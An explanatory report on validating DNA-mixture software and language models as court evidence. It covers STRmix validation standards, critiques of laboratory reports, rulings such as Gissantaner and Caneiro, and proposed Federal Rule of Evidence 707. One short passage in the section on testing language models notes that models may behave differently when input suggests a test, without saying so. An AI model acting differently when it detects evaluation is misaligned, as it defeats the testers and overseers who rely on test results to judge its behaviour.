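Relatives are another unusual case that an average can miss. The Virginia study's random profiles represented unrelated people, but siblings inherit the same two alleles at a locus a quarter of the time. *False donors and Importance sampling* gives an example with DNA from a single person, where the LR was 8.79 × 10¹⁸ if everyone else in the population was assumed to be unrelated to the suspect. Allowing for relatives, in a city of 658,000 people with two children per family, reduced it to 2.17 × 10¹², a factor of about four million. The evidence is still very strong, but nearly all the remaining doubt concerns the suspect's close relatives. A laboratory therefore has to test its software on profiles from brothers to measure how often it wrongly includes one.

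The limits of the range are harder to define for language models. A DNA laboratory can describe a sample by the number of contributors and the amount and condition of the DNA. An applicant's file may be unusual in its length, language, layout or work history, and testers may not know in advance which of these matter. They can start with the kinds of file that people find difficult, then choose more cases based on the model's errors.

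### Testing a language model

A language model's training data may have included the test questions and answers, which would make its score better than its performance on new cases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends keeping questions or answers private. NIST (2026) has started a program that tests models on data their developers cannot see. An agency can build its own private set from recent files. If it sends them to a hosted model, it should make sure the provider does not use them for training.

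The test files should also look like ordinary files. Models sometimes behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and the Network warns that they may do so without mentioning it in their answers.

Discretionary decisions are harder to validate because they may have no agreed true answer. A laboratory knows whose DNA it put into a mixture, but nobody knows in the same way which of two competent applicants deserves an interview. Past decisions are a poor substitute because a system that copied their mistakes would get a high score. It is better to have several qualified people decide each case independently, without seeing the system's answer. Where they agree, the testers can treat their answer as known.

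In cases where the experts disagree, the testers can measure whether the system disagrees with them more often than they disagree with one another. The testers can also check whether the system's answer changes when they rerun it or alter an irrelevant detail. They should keep these cases in the study, because the system will have to decide similar ones in use, but they should not report the results as accuracy.

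Even a factual test can have mistakes in its answer key. If 2% of the key is wrong, a perfect system will appear to have an error rate of 2%, so the test cannot show that a system's error rate is 1%. Researchers at Princeton University found such mistakes in τ-bench, a well-known customer service test. Some AI agents were rightly confident that they had solved a task, but they looked overconfident because the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, confidence better predicted success for almost every agent.

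Testers often use another language model to mark the answers, which adds that model's errors to the results. The Network recommends comparing a representative sample of the model's marks with human judgments. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that testers can average out variation by adding more cases, rewordings and runs, but cannot average out the effect of choosing a particular model, temperature or scoring method this way. To measure those effects, they have to repeat the test with other choices and report how much the result changes.

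### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version tested. If an agency tests 300 cases without an error and the provider then replaces the model, those tests place no limit on the new model's error rate. A newer model may not be more consistent. The Princeton University researchers studied 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy had risen steadily, while reliability, which included consistency between runs, had improved only slightly.

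The most efficient retest runs the old and new versions on the same cases, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. In Wang's example of 164 programming problems, testers who treat the two versions' results as unrelated samples need a gap of about 11 percentage points to be confident that the difference is real. Comparing the versions problem by problem and averaging several runs can reduce the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

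The testers should also count the individual decisions that changed. Suppose an update corrects 40 decisions out of 1,000 and makes 40 others wrong. Average accuracy is the same, but 80 people would get a different result. Some of these changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation, so the testers also need the old version's flip rate.

A provider may also change a hosted model without notice, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save memory or by introducing a bug in the software that runs it. An agency can look for such changes by sending the same test cases every day. If a change affects 5% of answers, 59 independent cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. This check works only if the answers are normally identical from day to day. Otherwise, the agency has to measure how often answers normally change and look for an increase.

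Changes outside the model can require a retest too. A new pass mark, a reworded instruction or a different program for reading PDF files can change the decisions. Likewise, a DNA laboratory that changes its peak-detection settings needs to repeat its tests even if it keeps the same version of STRmix.

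## Do validation standards for DNA software find its faults?

Before an American laboratory uses a DNA program in criminal cases, it has to test the program on samples from known contributors. Two documents guide these tests. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), a body of about 50 scientists from laboratories in the United States and Canada, published the first, a set of guidelines, in June 2015. The guidelines are formally voluntary, but the Superior Court of New Jersey, in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), called them de facto standards because the FBI requires laboratories to comply with them to access the national DNA database. The second document, ASB 018, is a formal standard whose first edition the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020.

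Both documents divide testing between the developer and the laboratory. In developmental validation, the developer shows that the method works in general and describes its known limits. In internal validation, each laboratory then tests the program with its own equipment, settings and sample types, and uses the results to set its operational range. Under ASB 018, the developer's tests cannot replace the laboratory's.

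ASB 018 requires a laboratory to examine sensitivity, specificity, precision and accuracy. Sensitivity is whether true contributors get likelihood ratios (LRs) that support inclusion, and specificity is whether non-contributors get LRs that support exclusion. Precision is how much the results vary between runs. Accuracy has an unusually narrow meaning in the standard, which is whether the program gives the same LR as a hand calculation or another program. This comparison is closer to verification than to a test of whether the answer is true, and it works only for simple samples. The standard sets no minimum number of samples and no maximum error rate. A laboratory's technical leader decides how much testing is enough.

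Courts give weight to compliance. In *Anderson*, the trial judge counted TrueAllele's compliance with both documents as a reason to admit its result.

### Five compliant reports

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined whether compliance deserves that weight. They searched the only central public repository of laboratories' validation reports that they knew of and found five for this kind of software, though they estimate that about 100 exist. The five reports, dated 2016 to 2024, all concerned STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. The researchers listed everything that ASB 018 says a laboratory "shall" do and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy it. All five reports could pass. They then compared the reports with the standard's own aims and found gaps in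 what the laboratories tested, what they counted as acceptable, how they measured it, what they concluded and what they disclosed.

The laboratories often left the analyst out of the test. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the program the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate. That leaves out a source of error. In New York's 2021 report, analysts estimated too few contributors for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some true contributors to such mixtures then got ratios that favoured exclusion. ASB 018 allows laboratories to supply the true number because it defines the system as software and hardware, excluding the user. Another gap was in testing mixtures of relatives, who share many alleles. Colorado and Maryland built such mixtures, but New York and Palm Beach said only that their samples had varying amounts of allele sharing, which is true of almost any set of mixtures.

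The laboratories rarely stated in advance what result would count as a failure. Maryland found false inclusion rates of up to 1.3% and false exclusion rates of up to 16%. It concluded that STRmix had performed "as expected", although it had not said what results it expected. New York's first report described the ratios from repeated runs as "close", which meant within a factor of ten of each other, except for the four-person mixture.

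A laboratory could easily set a stricter test. In theory, no more than about one unrelated person in *x* should get an LR of *x* or more, so a laboratory that compares 10,000 unrelated people with its mixtures should see at most about 100 LRs above 100. If it saw 300, it would have found a fault. Michael Coble, a forensic scientist who testified for the prosecution in *Caneiro*, proposed a nearly identical rule as the most concise way to state STRmix's error rate.

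The measurements also often used few or simple samples. All five laboratories checked accuracy only on samples from one person, although ASB 018 also allows simple two-person mixtures. To measure run-to-run variation, New York used eight mixtures in 2021 and Maryland used one. Palm Beach did not measure it for the new version, and relied on tests of an older version and on other experiments. Such small tests would probably miss a rare failure of the random walk. STRmix wrongly returned zero in two of the 308 two-person comparisons by Riman and colleagues. If that rate also held for four-person mixtures, comparing one such mixture with its four contributors would have less than a 3% chance of revealing the problem. Maryland's other tests included 17 five-person mixtures, but even a perfect record on those would be consistent with a 16% failure rate for such mixtures.

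When tests went wrong, no laboratory responded by ruling out a type of sample. New York described false inclusions as "not a failure of STRmix" and ratios of zero as "non-intuitive". It said a trained analyst would notice the odd results and rerun the program, but it did not test whether analysts do. Colorado found several false exclusions and advised its analysts to be cautious.

Some laboratories set a limit on the ratios they report. New York treats anything between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. This rule would have removed the largest ratio that STRmix gave a non-contributor in Riman and colleagues' tests, 587. Jin and colleagues object that it does not stop very large false ratios. It would not have caught the ratios of about a million that siblings got in Gill and colleagues' simulation. It also would not catch a ratio of zero wrongly given to a true contributor, because zero is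 below the range and counts as an exclusion.

Finally, outsiders could not check much of the work. The reports often said that the amounts and proportions of DNA varied, without giving the full ranges. New York's first report said that all non-contributors in one test had ratios that were very low or zero, but its charts showed several false inclusions. The report did not give the exact values.

Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. On their most generous reading, a laboratory could comply by doing very little:

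| Wording in ASB 018 | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| "address" precision | Mention the variation between runs somewhere in the report |
| "consider the effect" of a wrong number of contributors | Change the number and note whether the ratio rises or falls |
| "sufficient studies" of variability | Test two samples |
| Samples that represent the laboratory's intended casework | Call the samples suitable, without stating what the casework includes |
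| "limitations" of the system | Publish results without restricting any use |

The study has limits. Five reports on one program may not represent the rest, and the researchers judged the laboratories' work from documents. Three of the reports predate ASB 018, and only Maryland claims compliance with it. A strict accreditor might reject some readings the researchers accepted. Two of the five authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as experts about this software, and Adams was a defence witness in *Caneiro*. But the main finding is about what the standard's wording permits, and anyone can check it against the standard and the five public reports.

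### What software engineers want

Laboratory validation mostly tests the program's output. Many software engineers say this is not enough, and a judge heard their argument in *Caneiro*. Prosecutors had charged the defendant with murdering four people, who were all related according to the DNA analyst's testimony. Two laboratories, the private company Bode Technology and the New Jersey State Police, had used different versions of STRmix on the evidence. The defence asked the court to exclude all STRmix results and called three software engineers.

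They relied on IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) explains the process. Before writing any code, the developers specify what the program must do in terms that can be tested. A requirement that a bridge "must hold a two-axle truck weighing 20,000 pounds" can be tested, for example, while "must hold the weight of traffic" is too vague. Testers then check each small unit of code, the units in combination, and the whole program. They record which requirement each test covers, so that anyone who later changes the code can see what else might be affected. They also check that the finished program meets the needs of the people it affects, including, in this case, defendants.

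IEEE 1012 has four levels of strictness, the highest for software whose failure could cause deaths or serious social or financial loss. At that level, the testers must be independent of the developers in technical work, management and budget. American regulators require verification and validation for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, though not always under this standard. The IEEE has told NIST that DNA software belongs at the highest level and that nobody should consider it reliable without independent checks. It counts laboratories that use a program among the parties with an interest in the program's success.

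The engineers thought STRmix had not met this standard. Its developers wrote the requirements document after the program. Paul Martin, who reviewed the code of both versions, saw no evidence that anyone had tested the older version's individual units. ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped create STRmix, also ran the tests. John Buckleton, one of the program's creators, answered that separate teams wrote and tested the code, and that the programmers were civil servants whose pay did not depend on the results.

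### What forensic scientists answer

The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025) replied that tests on known mixtures check the code, the model and the random walk together, because a serious fault in any of them would make the program include people who had not contributed or exclude people who had. By its count, 89 American laboratory systems had validated STRmix, some more than once. Buckleton testified that the developers had compared more than nine billion false contributors with mixtures. He also said that, to his knowledge, none of the 15 known coding errors had caused a large false inclusion.

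This is a strong argument against the claim that STRmix is full of serious hidden faults. An engineer can follow every step of IEEE 1012 and still build a program on a poor model of DNA, and testing it on DNA mixtures of known composition is the best way to discover that. The IEEE also warns that compliance cannot guarantee that software will not fail.

But the numbers are less impressive than they look. Testers can reuse one sample for any number of comparisons, as in the Virginia study. The comparisons can also detect only one kind of mistake, including someone who did not contribute. A test does not cover the whole process if the laboratory gives the program the true number of contributors, as Jin and colleagues found two laboratories did.

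The laboratories' independence is also open to question. Jin and colleagues found a memo in Colorado's report stating that ESR had submitted the summary and data files to the laboratory, and they found an ESR copyright notice on one of New York's reports. Buckleton said that ESR often helps laboratories set up the program, but that they make their own samples and validate it independently. Keith Inman, a defence expert, estimated that the New Jersey State Police had spent thousands of hours on its validation.

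In 2016, PCAST found that the published evidence supported some programs for mixtures of three people, provided that the person who contributed least had supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It wanted studies of harder mixtures, and said that research groups with no stake in the outcome should carry them out or take part. STRmix's developers and laboratory scientists responded by combining results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures. In 2,293 of these, at least one person had contributed less than 20% of the DNA.

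That study greatly extended the evidence, but it lacked the independence PCAST had asked for. The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office argued nobody else was likely to do so much work. Outsiders could do more if laboratories published their data. Buckleton said he had published more than 100 million of the nine billion comparisons, or roughly 1%. Jin and colleagues list NIST's final review of December 2024, by Butler and colleagues, among the works calling for laboratories to be more open about their validation.

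### Why the judge admitted the evidence

Judge Marc Lemieux of the Superior Court of New Jersey refused to exclude the STRmix results on March 6, 2025, after twelve days of testimony and argument. He wrote that no rule requires DNA software to follow IEEE 1012, and that what matters is how STRmix works, not how its developers built it. He also declined to class the program with aircraft controls or radiation machines, because their failures may cause immediate or irreversible harm, whereas a DNA result has to pass through an expert's testimony, cross-examination and a jury.

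This last reason depends on lawyers and jurors being able to spot a fault. They might notice a result that contradicts the other evidence, but they are unlikely to notice that a coding error has turned a ratio of a million into a billion, because either number would look normal. The judge answered that STRmix writes out its calculations, so an expert can check any of them, though he accepted that this takes time and that nobody will check them all.

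The judge was unimpressed by most of the engineers. He gave minimal weight to Mats Heimdahl, who had criticized the paperwork without examining the program in depth and had misreported newspaper articles in earlier cases. He also gave minimal weight to Adams, who had been unable to build a working copy of STRmix during his three-day review and, the judge found, had not asked the developers for help. The judge gave significant weight to Martin, but Martin's testimony partly helped the prosecution. Martin called the code "quite good", though he had read only parts of it closely and had not been looking for bugs. The judge gave great weight to two Bode employees who used STRmix in their daily work.

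These specific criticisms do not show that the judge dismissed software engineering as a field. But he went too far when he wrote that verification has nothing to do with whether a program functions reliably. If the code does not carry out the intended calculation, the answers may be wrong even if the underlying science is good.

The judge treated the lack of independent research as a minor problem. He noted that at least one of STRmix's three principal developers had written or co-written 95 of the more than a hundred peer-reviewed articles on it, but he considered anonymous peer review a sufficient safeguard. He called PCAST's request for independent studies a non-binding comment. However, peer reviewers usually read a paper about the model, and Martin pointed out that a paper does not show whether the programmers coded the model correctly.

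He also rejected the defence's claim that any ratio above 1 for a non-contributor is an error. He was right that some are unavoidable, because unrelated people share alleles by chance. But a laboratory then needs another way to recognize faults, or it can dismiss any false inclusion as a coincidence. It could, for example, check whether large ratios for non-contributors occur more often than expected by chance.

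In court, a defence lawyer entered the same data and settings as in an earlier test, and STRmix gave identical results. The two runs probably used the same seed. If so, the demonstration successfully replayed the earlier test but did not show how much the result might vary from run to run.

### Which faults would each method find?

The dispute is easier to judge by looking at particular faults. Some have occurred, while others are risks noted by the engineers or in the validation reports.

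| Fault | Would tests on known mixtures find it? | Would checks of the code and arithmetic find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The random walk misses a true contributor's genotype | Yes, with enough mixtures | Probably not, because the code does what its designers intended |
| The program leaves one locus out of the calculation | Often not | Yes |
| A number is too large for the space the program reserves for it | Only if a test sample produces such a number | Yes, if the checker looks for it |
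| The analyst underestimates the number of contributors | Only if analysts make the estimate in the test | No |
| The analyst wrongly excludes someone by eye | Only if the test includes that step | No |

Tests on known mixtures exposed the zeros that STRmix gave for C02 and H06. An engineer checking the code against its specification would probably have passed the program, because it carried out a random walk of limited length, as specified. Recalculating the ratio from the program's weights would also have given zero.

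Arithmetic errors are harder to see in tests on known mixtures, because nobody knows exactly what the LR should be. Suppose a true contributor has an LR of 18.75 at each of twenty loci, for a total of about 3 × 10²⁵. If the program accidentally leaves out one locus, the total falls to about 1.5 × 10²⁴. That is still overwhelming support for including the person, so the test counts as a success. A reviewer who examined the code of FST, a program developed in New York, found that it left some loci out of its calculations.

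STRmix's history supports the engineers. Steven Myers, a criminologist at the California Department of Justice, found three of its coding errors by repeating every calculation for individual samples in a spreadsheet. The Superior Court of New Jersey mentions this work but also says that testing on known samples had revealed every coding error so far. Myers compared the program's arithmetic with his own, a method that works without knowing whose DNA is in the samples. This is a form of verification, and Myers did it from outside the company. Buckleton described the known errors as minor and said that many did not affect the ratio. But according to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, he had also written that changes to the code had altered some ratios by more than a factor of ten.

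Other faults stay hidden until an unusual input triggers them. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and worked correctly until 2000 approached. Martin raised a similar concern about the version of STRmix that Bode had used. It lacked SafeMath, a feature that checks whether a number has become too large for the space reserved for it. The later version had it, and Martin thought an independent review would have caught the omission earlier. Nobody showed that the problem had ever affected a result, but thousands of successful tests could not rule it out unless some involved numbers that large.

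Neither approach would necessarily have found the clearest mistake to emerge at the hearing, which was an analyst's. Danielle Reed of Bode had compared one sample with the family members' profiles by eye and excluded one family member without running that comparison in STRmix. In court, a defence lawyer who had trained on the program ran it and got an LR of 9,730, which favoured inclusion but was below Bode's threshold for reporting. Reed explained that the laboratory had since changed its rule and would no longer exclude that person. Bode could have found the problem earlier by having its analysts make the same kind of visual exclusions on mixtures from known people and counting how many true contributors they rejected.

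## When do courts exclude or limit software evidence?

American judges usually admit results from DNA software. When they exclude a result, they mostly do so because nobody has shown that the program works on samples like the one in the case, or in the laboratory that tested the sample. They rarely find the program unreliable in general.

Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, reports in *Appellate Decisions* (2026) that judges have admitted the program after a challenge more than fifty times, in seventeen states and five federal districts, and that it was upheld in all nine appeals. STRmix's vendor publicizes a ruling in which a federal judge in New York wrote that courts had "overwhelmingly admitted" testimony based on the program's results. Vendors have little reason to advertise their defeats, and neither says how many challenges succeeded, so these figures do not show how often courts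 exclude this evidence.

Each ruling that admits software evidence also makes the next one easier to win. In a 2025 New York state case, prosecutors argued that scientists generally accept STRmix, citing both the number of laboratories that use it and the number of courts that have admitted it. But many rulings may rest on the same few studies. In 2020, the federal appeals court for New York (the Second Circuit) found that scientists accepted FST, a program only one laboratory had used. According to a reviewer of its code, FST left some loci out of its calculations.

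### Three exclusions

In *People v. Hillary* (2016), a New York case about the murder of a twelve-year-old boy, the judge excluded a STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation of the program. The laboratory had produced a DNA chart from a scraping under the boy's fingernail, and one of STRmix's creators had run the program on it. The judge's reason was sensible, because STRmix relies on estimates of how much peak heights and stutter vary in the laboratory that made the chart, and tests in another laboratory do not show that those estimates are right. An analysis of the same scraping with TrueAllele had given a different result. The defendant was later acquitted.

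In *United States v. Ortiz*, a federal court in Southern California excluded a likelihood ratio (LR) of 540 million for a DNA mixture that the laboratory had attributed to five people. Even an LR this large depends on the number of contributors, which someone chooses before the program calculates the LR. That choice was often wrong in New York's validation tests of five-person mixtures.

In *United States v. Johnston* (March 2025), a federal judge in New York ruled against DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used, for reasons that better software could not have resolved. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a brief by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues for the Legal Aid Society and two associations of defence lawyers, describes the ruling. The judge found the evidence unreliable because there were gaps in the laboratory's capabilities, the government had not given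 the laboratory facts it needed, and the relatives' DNA made the mixture unusually complex. She also found it irrelevant, since nobody disputed that the defendant's DNA was on his own comforter, and ruled that presenting it as meaningful would unfairly prejudice the jury.

The second reason matters most for other cases. Prosecutors wanted to use the DNA as evidence of an assault, but a likelihood ratio only bears on whose DNA is present. Hausman and colleagues add that the analyst compared the wrong explanations, because the realistic alternatives to the defendant were the few people who used the comforter. The government appealed to the Second Circuit (No. 25-753), and the defence groups filed their brief in December 2025. No decision appears to have been published by early December 2026.

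### Gissantaner

The most influential ruling concerned Daniel Gissantaner, a Michigan man who could not legally have a gun because of a felony conviction. An argument between neighbours led one of them to tell the police that he had one, and the police found a pistol in a chest that belonged to his roommate. The state police laboratory concluded that three people's DNA was on the pistol, and STRmix estimated their shares at 68%, 25% and 7%. Gissantaner matched the smallest contributor, with an LR of 49 million. That person had left about 49 picograms of DNA, the amount in eight or nine cells.

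Judge Janet Neff excluded the result in 2019. Grits for Breakfast, a Texas blog on criminal justice, reports that the 2016 PCAST review persuaded her most. She treated PCAST's 20% minimum share for a contributor to a three-person mixture as a firm limit, but would still have allowed STRmix results for simpler samples. She was also troubled that STRmix's developers had carried out most of the studies and that the software did not meet every international standard for writing software. Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020), an announcement of legal scholars' brief in the appeal, says her ruling focused more narrowly on the Michigan laboratory's failure to validate STRmix properly for samples this complex.

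Neff noticed the random walk. She wrote that "the results of no two analyses will be completely the same", and elsewhere quoted an article saying that a technique needs measurements others can replicate if it is to be broadly useful. But she did not list the random walk among her reasons for excluding the evidence, as Grits for Breakfast points out with some frustration.

She was probably right to leave it out in that form. Two runs with the same seed should agree exactly, and small differences between runs with new seeds would not matter here. If a second run had given an LR of 20 million, the jury would have had practically the same evidence. A very different answer from any run on this sample, such as an LR near 1 or zero, would have mattered. The laboratory could have looked for such a result by running the same file ten times with different seeds and comparing the results locus by locus.

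In March 2021, a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed the exclusion. Sutton (2021), in *United States v. Gissantaner*, went through each part of the *Daubert* test and found that Neff had misunderstood three of them:

| Question | Neff's view in 2019 | Sutton's answer in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Can scientists test the method? | Testing independent of the developer was inadequate | They can test it on known mixtures, and flaws in the testing do not make it untestable |
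| Has it passed peer review? | The studies should be independent of the developers | Anonymous review is usually enough, and more than 50 reviewed articles discussed STRmix |
| Do scientists generally accept it? | Computer scientists disputed it, as did critics of its use on tiny samples | Acceptance need not be unanimous, and more than 45 laboratories used it |

Sutton relied for error rates on a study of 300,000 people whose DNA was not in the mixtures. STRmix excluded 99.1% of them, and most of its mistakes had low LRs. The study supports STRmix in general, but it does not settle whether the result in this case was right. The 0.9% error rate probably overstates the chance that an unrelated person would get an LR of 49 million. It also averages over many samples, so it does not show how often the program is wrong about someone who left eight or nine cells.

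Sutton had better evidence on that point. The Michigan laboratory had tested one mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 4% of the DNA and another in which the smallest contributor supplied 26 picograms. Its supplementary data included a laboratory-made mixture that combined a small share (3.2%) with a small amount (32 picograms). The FBI and other laboratories had also tested such samples. Neff had objected that the Michigan summary did not mention these tests and that the later data gave neither the LRs nor the false-positive rates. Sutton replied that the government had offered more data and she had declined it. He wrote that any remaining gaps should be addressed in cross-examination.

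This was a fair criticism of Neff's procedure, but it was too lenient on the laboratory. A laboratory can show that it tested a mixture without showing that the program gave the right answer. Without the likelihood ratios, a defence lawyer cannot tell whether those tests support or undermine the result in the case.

Another of Sutton's arguments is weaker. He found it puzzling that Neff trusted STRmix's estimate that the third person left only 7% of the DNA but doubted its results for contributors at that level. A program may correctly estimate that a third person left very little DNA without being able to identify that person.

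Sutton's argument about the experts was stronger. Neff had appointed two supposedly independent experts, who disagreed about whether STRmix was reliable for this sample. But one of them, Dan Krane, had already worked on the case for the defence and was president of the firm that employed the defence's expert. The other considered STRmix reliable both in general and for this sample.

The opinion does not discuss whether another run would have given a similar LR. The court's reasoning about average error rates would not reveal a discrepancy between runs either. The failures on mixtures C02 and H06 made up only 0.65% of the comparisons in that study. This is below the error rate Sutton considered acceptable, although his figure was for false inclusions and these were false exclusions.

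Sutton did leave room to limit the evidence. A judge who worries that jurors will misunderstand an LR can control how the lawyers describe it. The defence can still test the program and argue that eight or nine cells might have reached the gun through the roommate or a shared object. The government must also prove possession beyond a reasonable doubt, and the DNA alone might not be enough.

The ruling is binding only in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and three other states. The Third Circuit agreed with "substantially all" of Sutton's points when it upheld TrueAllele in *Anderson* in March 2026.

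### Who must prove reliability?

In federal court, the side offering expert evidence must show the judge that it more likely than not meets each requirement of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. If the arguments about whether a laboratory's tests cover the sample are evenly balanced, the judge should exclude the result.

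According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, many judges had instead treated the requirements as questions of "weight", leaving the jury to hear the evidence and decide how much to trust it. A 2023 amendment therefore wrote the standard of proof into Rule 702. In May 2026, the committee also recommended seeking public comment on a similar default for other preliminary questions about admissibility.

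The amendment makes Sutton's treatment of the missing LRs harder to defend. If the laboratory's tests are the proof that STRmix works on tiny samples, the government should have to produce the results before the jury hears the evidence. Cross-examination is a poor substitute, because the defence lawyer can only point out that nobody has seen the missing data. Still, the Third Circuit endorsed most of *Gissantaner* more than two years after the amendment took effect, so the new wording has not clearly changed how appeals courts treat DNA software.

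### The presumption in England and Wales

For ordinary computer evidence, by contrast, courts in England and Wales presume that the computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. If they do, the prosecution has to prove that it was. From 1984, a statute required proof that a computer was working properly before a court could rely on its records. Parliament abolished this requirement in 1999, as the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, had recommended in 1997. An older presumption, which courts had developed for mechanical instruments, then applied to computers.

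The Post Office scandal showed how hard the presumption can be to rebut. Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed missing money, prosecutors charged the people who ran the branches with theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that used Horizon data. In 2019, the High Court found in a civil case that faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in a single Act in 2024.

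The Post Office also contributed by failing to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about faults. These failures made the presumption more dangerous, because the accused needed evidence that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. A branch manager could see that the total was wrong, but could not inspect the program or know that other branches had similar problems. Some of Horizon's faults appeared only in particular circumstances, so a normal day's trading did not show that the system had worked correctly earlier.

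A presumption that a system works properly is even less useful when the system is stochastic. STRmix was working as designed when it missed a true contributor's genotype in C02. A language model that approves an applicant in six runs and refuses the same applicant in the seventh may have no fault that an engineer would recognize. In England and Wales, the presumption alone does not make DNA results admissible, because expert evidence must also have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. But when evidence is presented without an expert, a challenger who can show only that a second run gave a different result might still have to argue that this counts as a malfunction.

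In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the presumption, then still in force. Requiring proof for every computer record would bring back the burden that the Law Commission had criticized, for example in cases that depend on routine phone bills. A narrower rule would need to identify which systems deserve more scrutiny, a problem American rule-makers have also struggled with.

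### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers AI when an expert relies on it, but it may not apply if nobody calls an expert. In an example from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works could present the result to a jury. A lawyer might also submit a computer's output with a certificate that shows it is genuine but not that it is correct. The committee designed Rule 707 to stop lawyers from avoiding the reliability test in these ways.

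In May 2025, the committee voted 8–1 to publish the first version, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer. The public could comment from August 2025 until February 2026, and the committee then revised the text:

| | Published version | Revised version, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness | The same kind of evidence, if it is a product of artificial intelligence |
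| What the judge must find | That it meets the requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out in full |
| Whether an expert must support it | Not required | Ordinarily required, but other proof is allowed in exceptional cases |
| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the accompanying note | Required, in time for a fair chance to respond |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts beyond reasonable dispute, such as a distance from Google Maps |

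Of 59 written comments on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the main argument in favour, which is that AI output often does the job of expert testimony and so should have to pass the same test.

Nicole Owens, a federal defender, told the committee in May that defence lawyers were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that then looks for patterns or works out relationships. The copy may need no expert, but the AI tool draws conclusions that normally require one. Andrea Roth, a law professor who had worked on the proposal, warned that under the current rules a judge could admit those conclusions through an ordinary witness with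 no reliability test.

The Department of Justice would prefer no rule. It said that the use of such evidence without an expert was still a future problem, and that judges could already ask for an expert where necessary. It also feared that the rule would cover familiar technologies that now contain some AI. This last concern is serious, because prosecutors might have to defend routine tools repeatedly. But if judges can already demand proof, a rule requiring it should add little work in cases where they would have demanded it anyway.

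Others objected that the rule was too weak. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supported the aim but argued that the text would let in more unreliable evidence. Some comments similarly warned that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might encourage lawyers to stop calling experts. The revised version largely addresses this by ordinarily requiring an expert to explain how the system produced its output. But that expert might only have to satisfy the judge before trial, so the jury could still see the output without hearing anyone cross-examined about it. The draft note therefore suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a machine is right.

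One submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) argued that Rule 702 was written for human experts and that the committee should write separate standards for machines. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, replied that the same AI result would then face one test if offered with an expert and another if offered without one. This is a good reason to keep the four requirements the same, but the committee could still explain what they mean for software.

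On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised version for comment yet because it first wanted to hear from AI specialists and practising lawyers at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the conference was set for October 15. The committee planned one panel of AI experts and one of litigators, and would also consider a draft rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes are difficult to detect. In a survey of 931 federal judges, only 15 had faced a deepfake challenge. That figure can be relevant to whether courts need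 a deepfake rule, but it does not measure how often they see unreliable AI analysis. Both proposals look unlikely to succeed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Would Rule 707 catch a lucky run?

The revised rule does not mention run-to-run variation, but the draft note lists "whether the output can be reproduced or audited" among the matters that a judge would usually consider. The list also includes what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it and whether the opponent has access to it.

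Reproducing an output may not show how often the model gives it. Suppose a prosecutor asks a language model whether messages on a phone show that its owner led a drug ring, and the model answers "yes" in 30% of runs. If the prosecutor runs it five times, the chance of at least one "yes" is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The prosecutor could record the seed of a "yes" run and discard the others. Anyone who replayed that run under the same conditions would get "yes" again, and a judge might conclude that the output was reproducible.

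The note's question about deleted records could expose this, but only if someone asks how many times the prosecutor ran the model. The other side should also be able to run it with new seeds. Five new runs would have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one answer other than "yes". The draft note suggests that an opponent might challenge AI output by showing such "prior inconsistencies", much as a lawyer can challenge a person who has told two different stories. For this to work, a party's pretrial notice would have to include the model version, instructions and settings, and come early enough for new runs.

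Testers could also find the problem during validation by running each case several times. But the note mentions only a low error rate, and a system can have a low error rate overall while giving inconsistent answers on the type of message in dispute.

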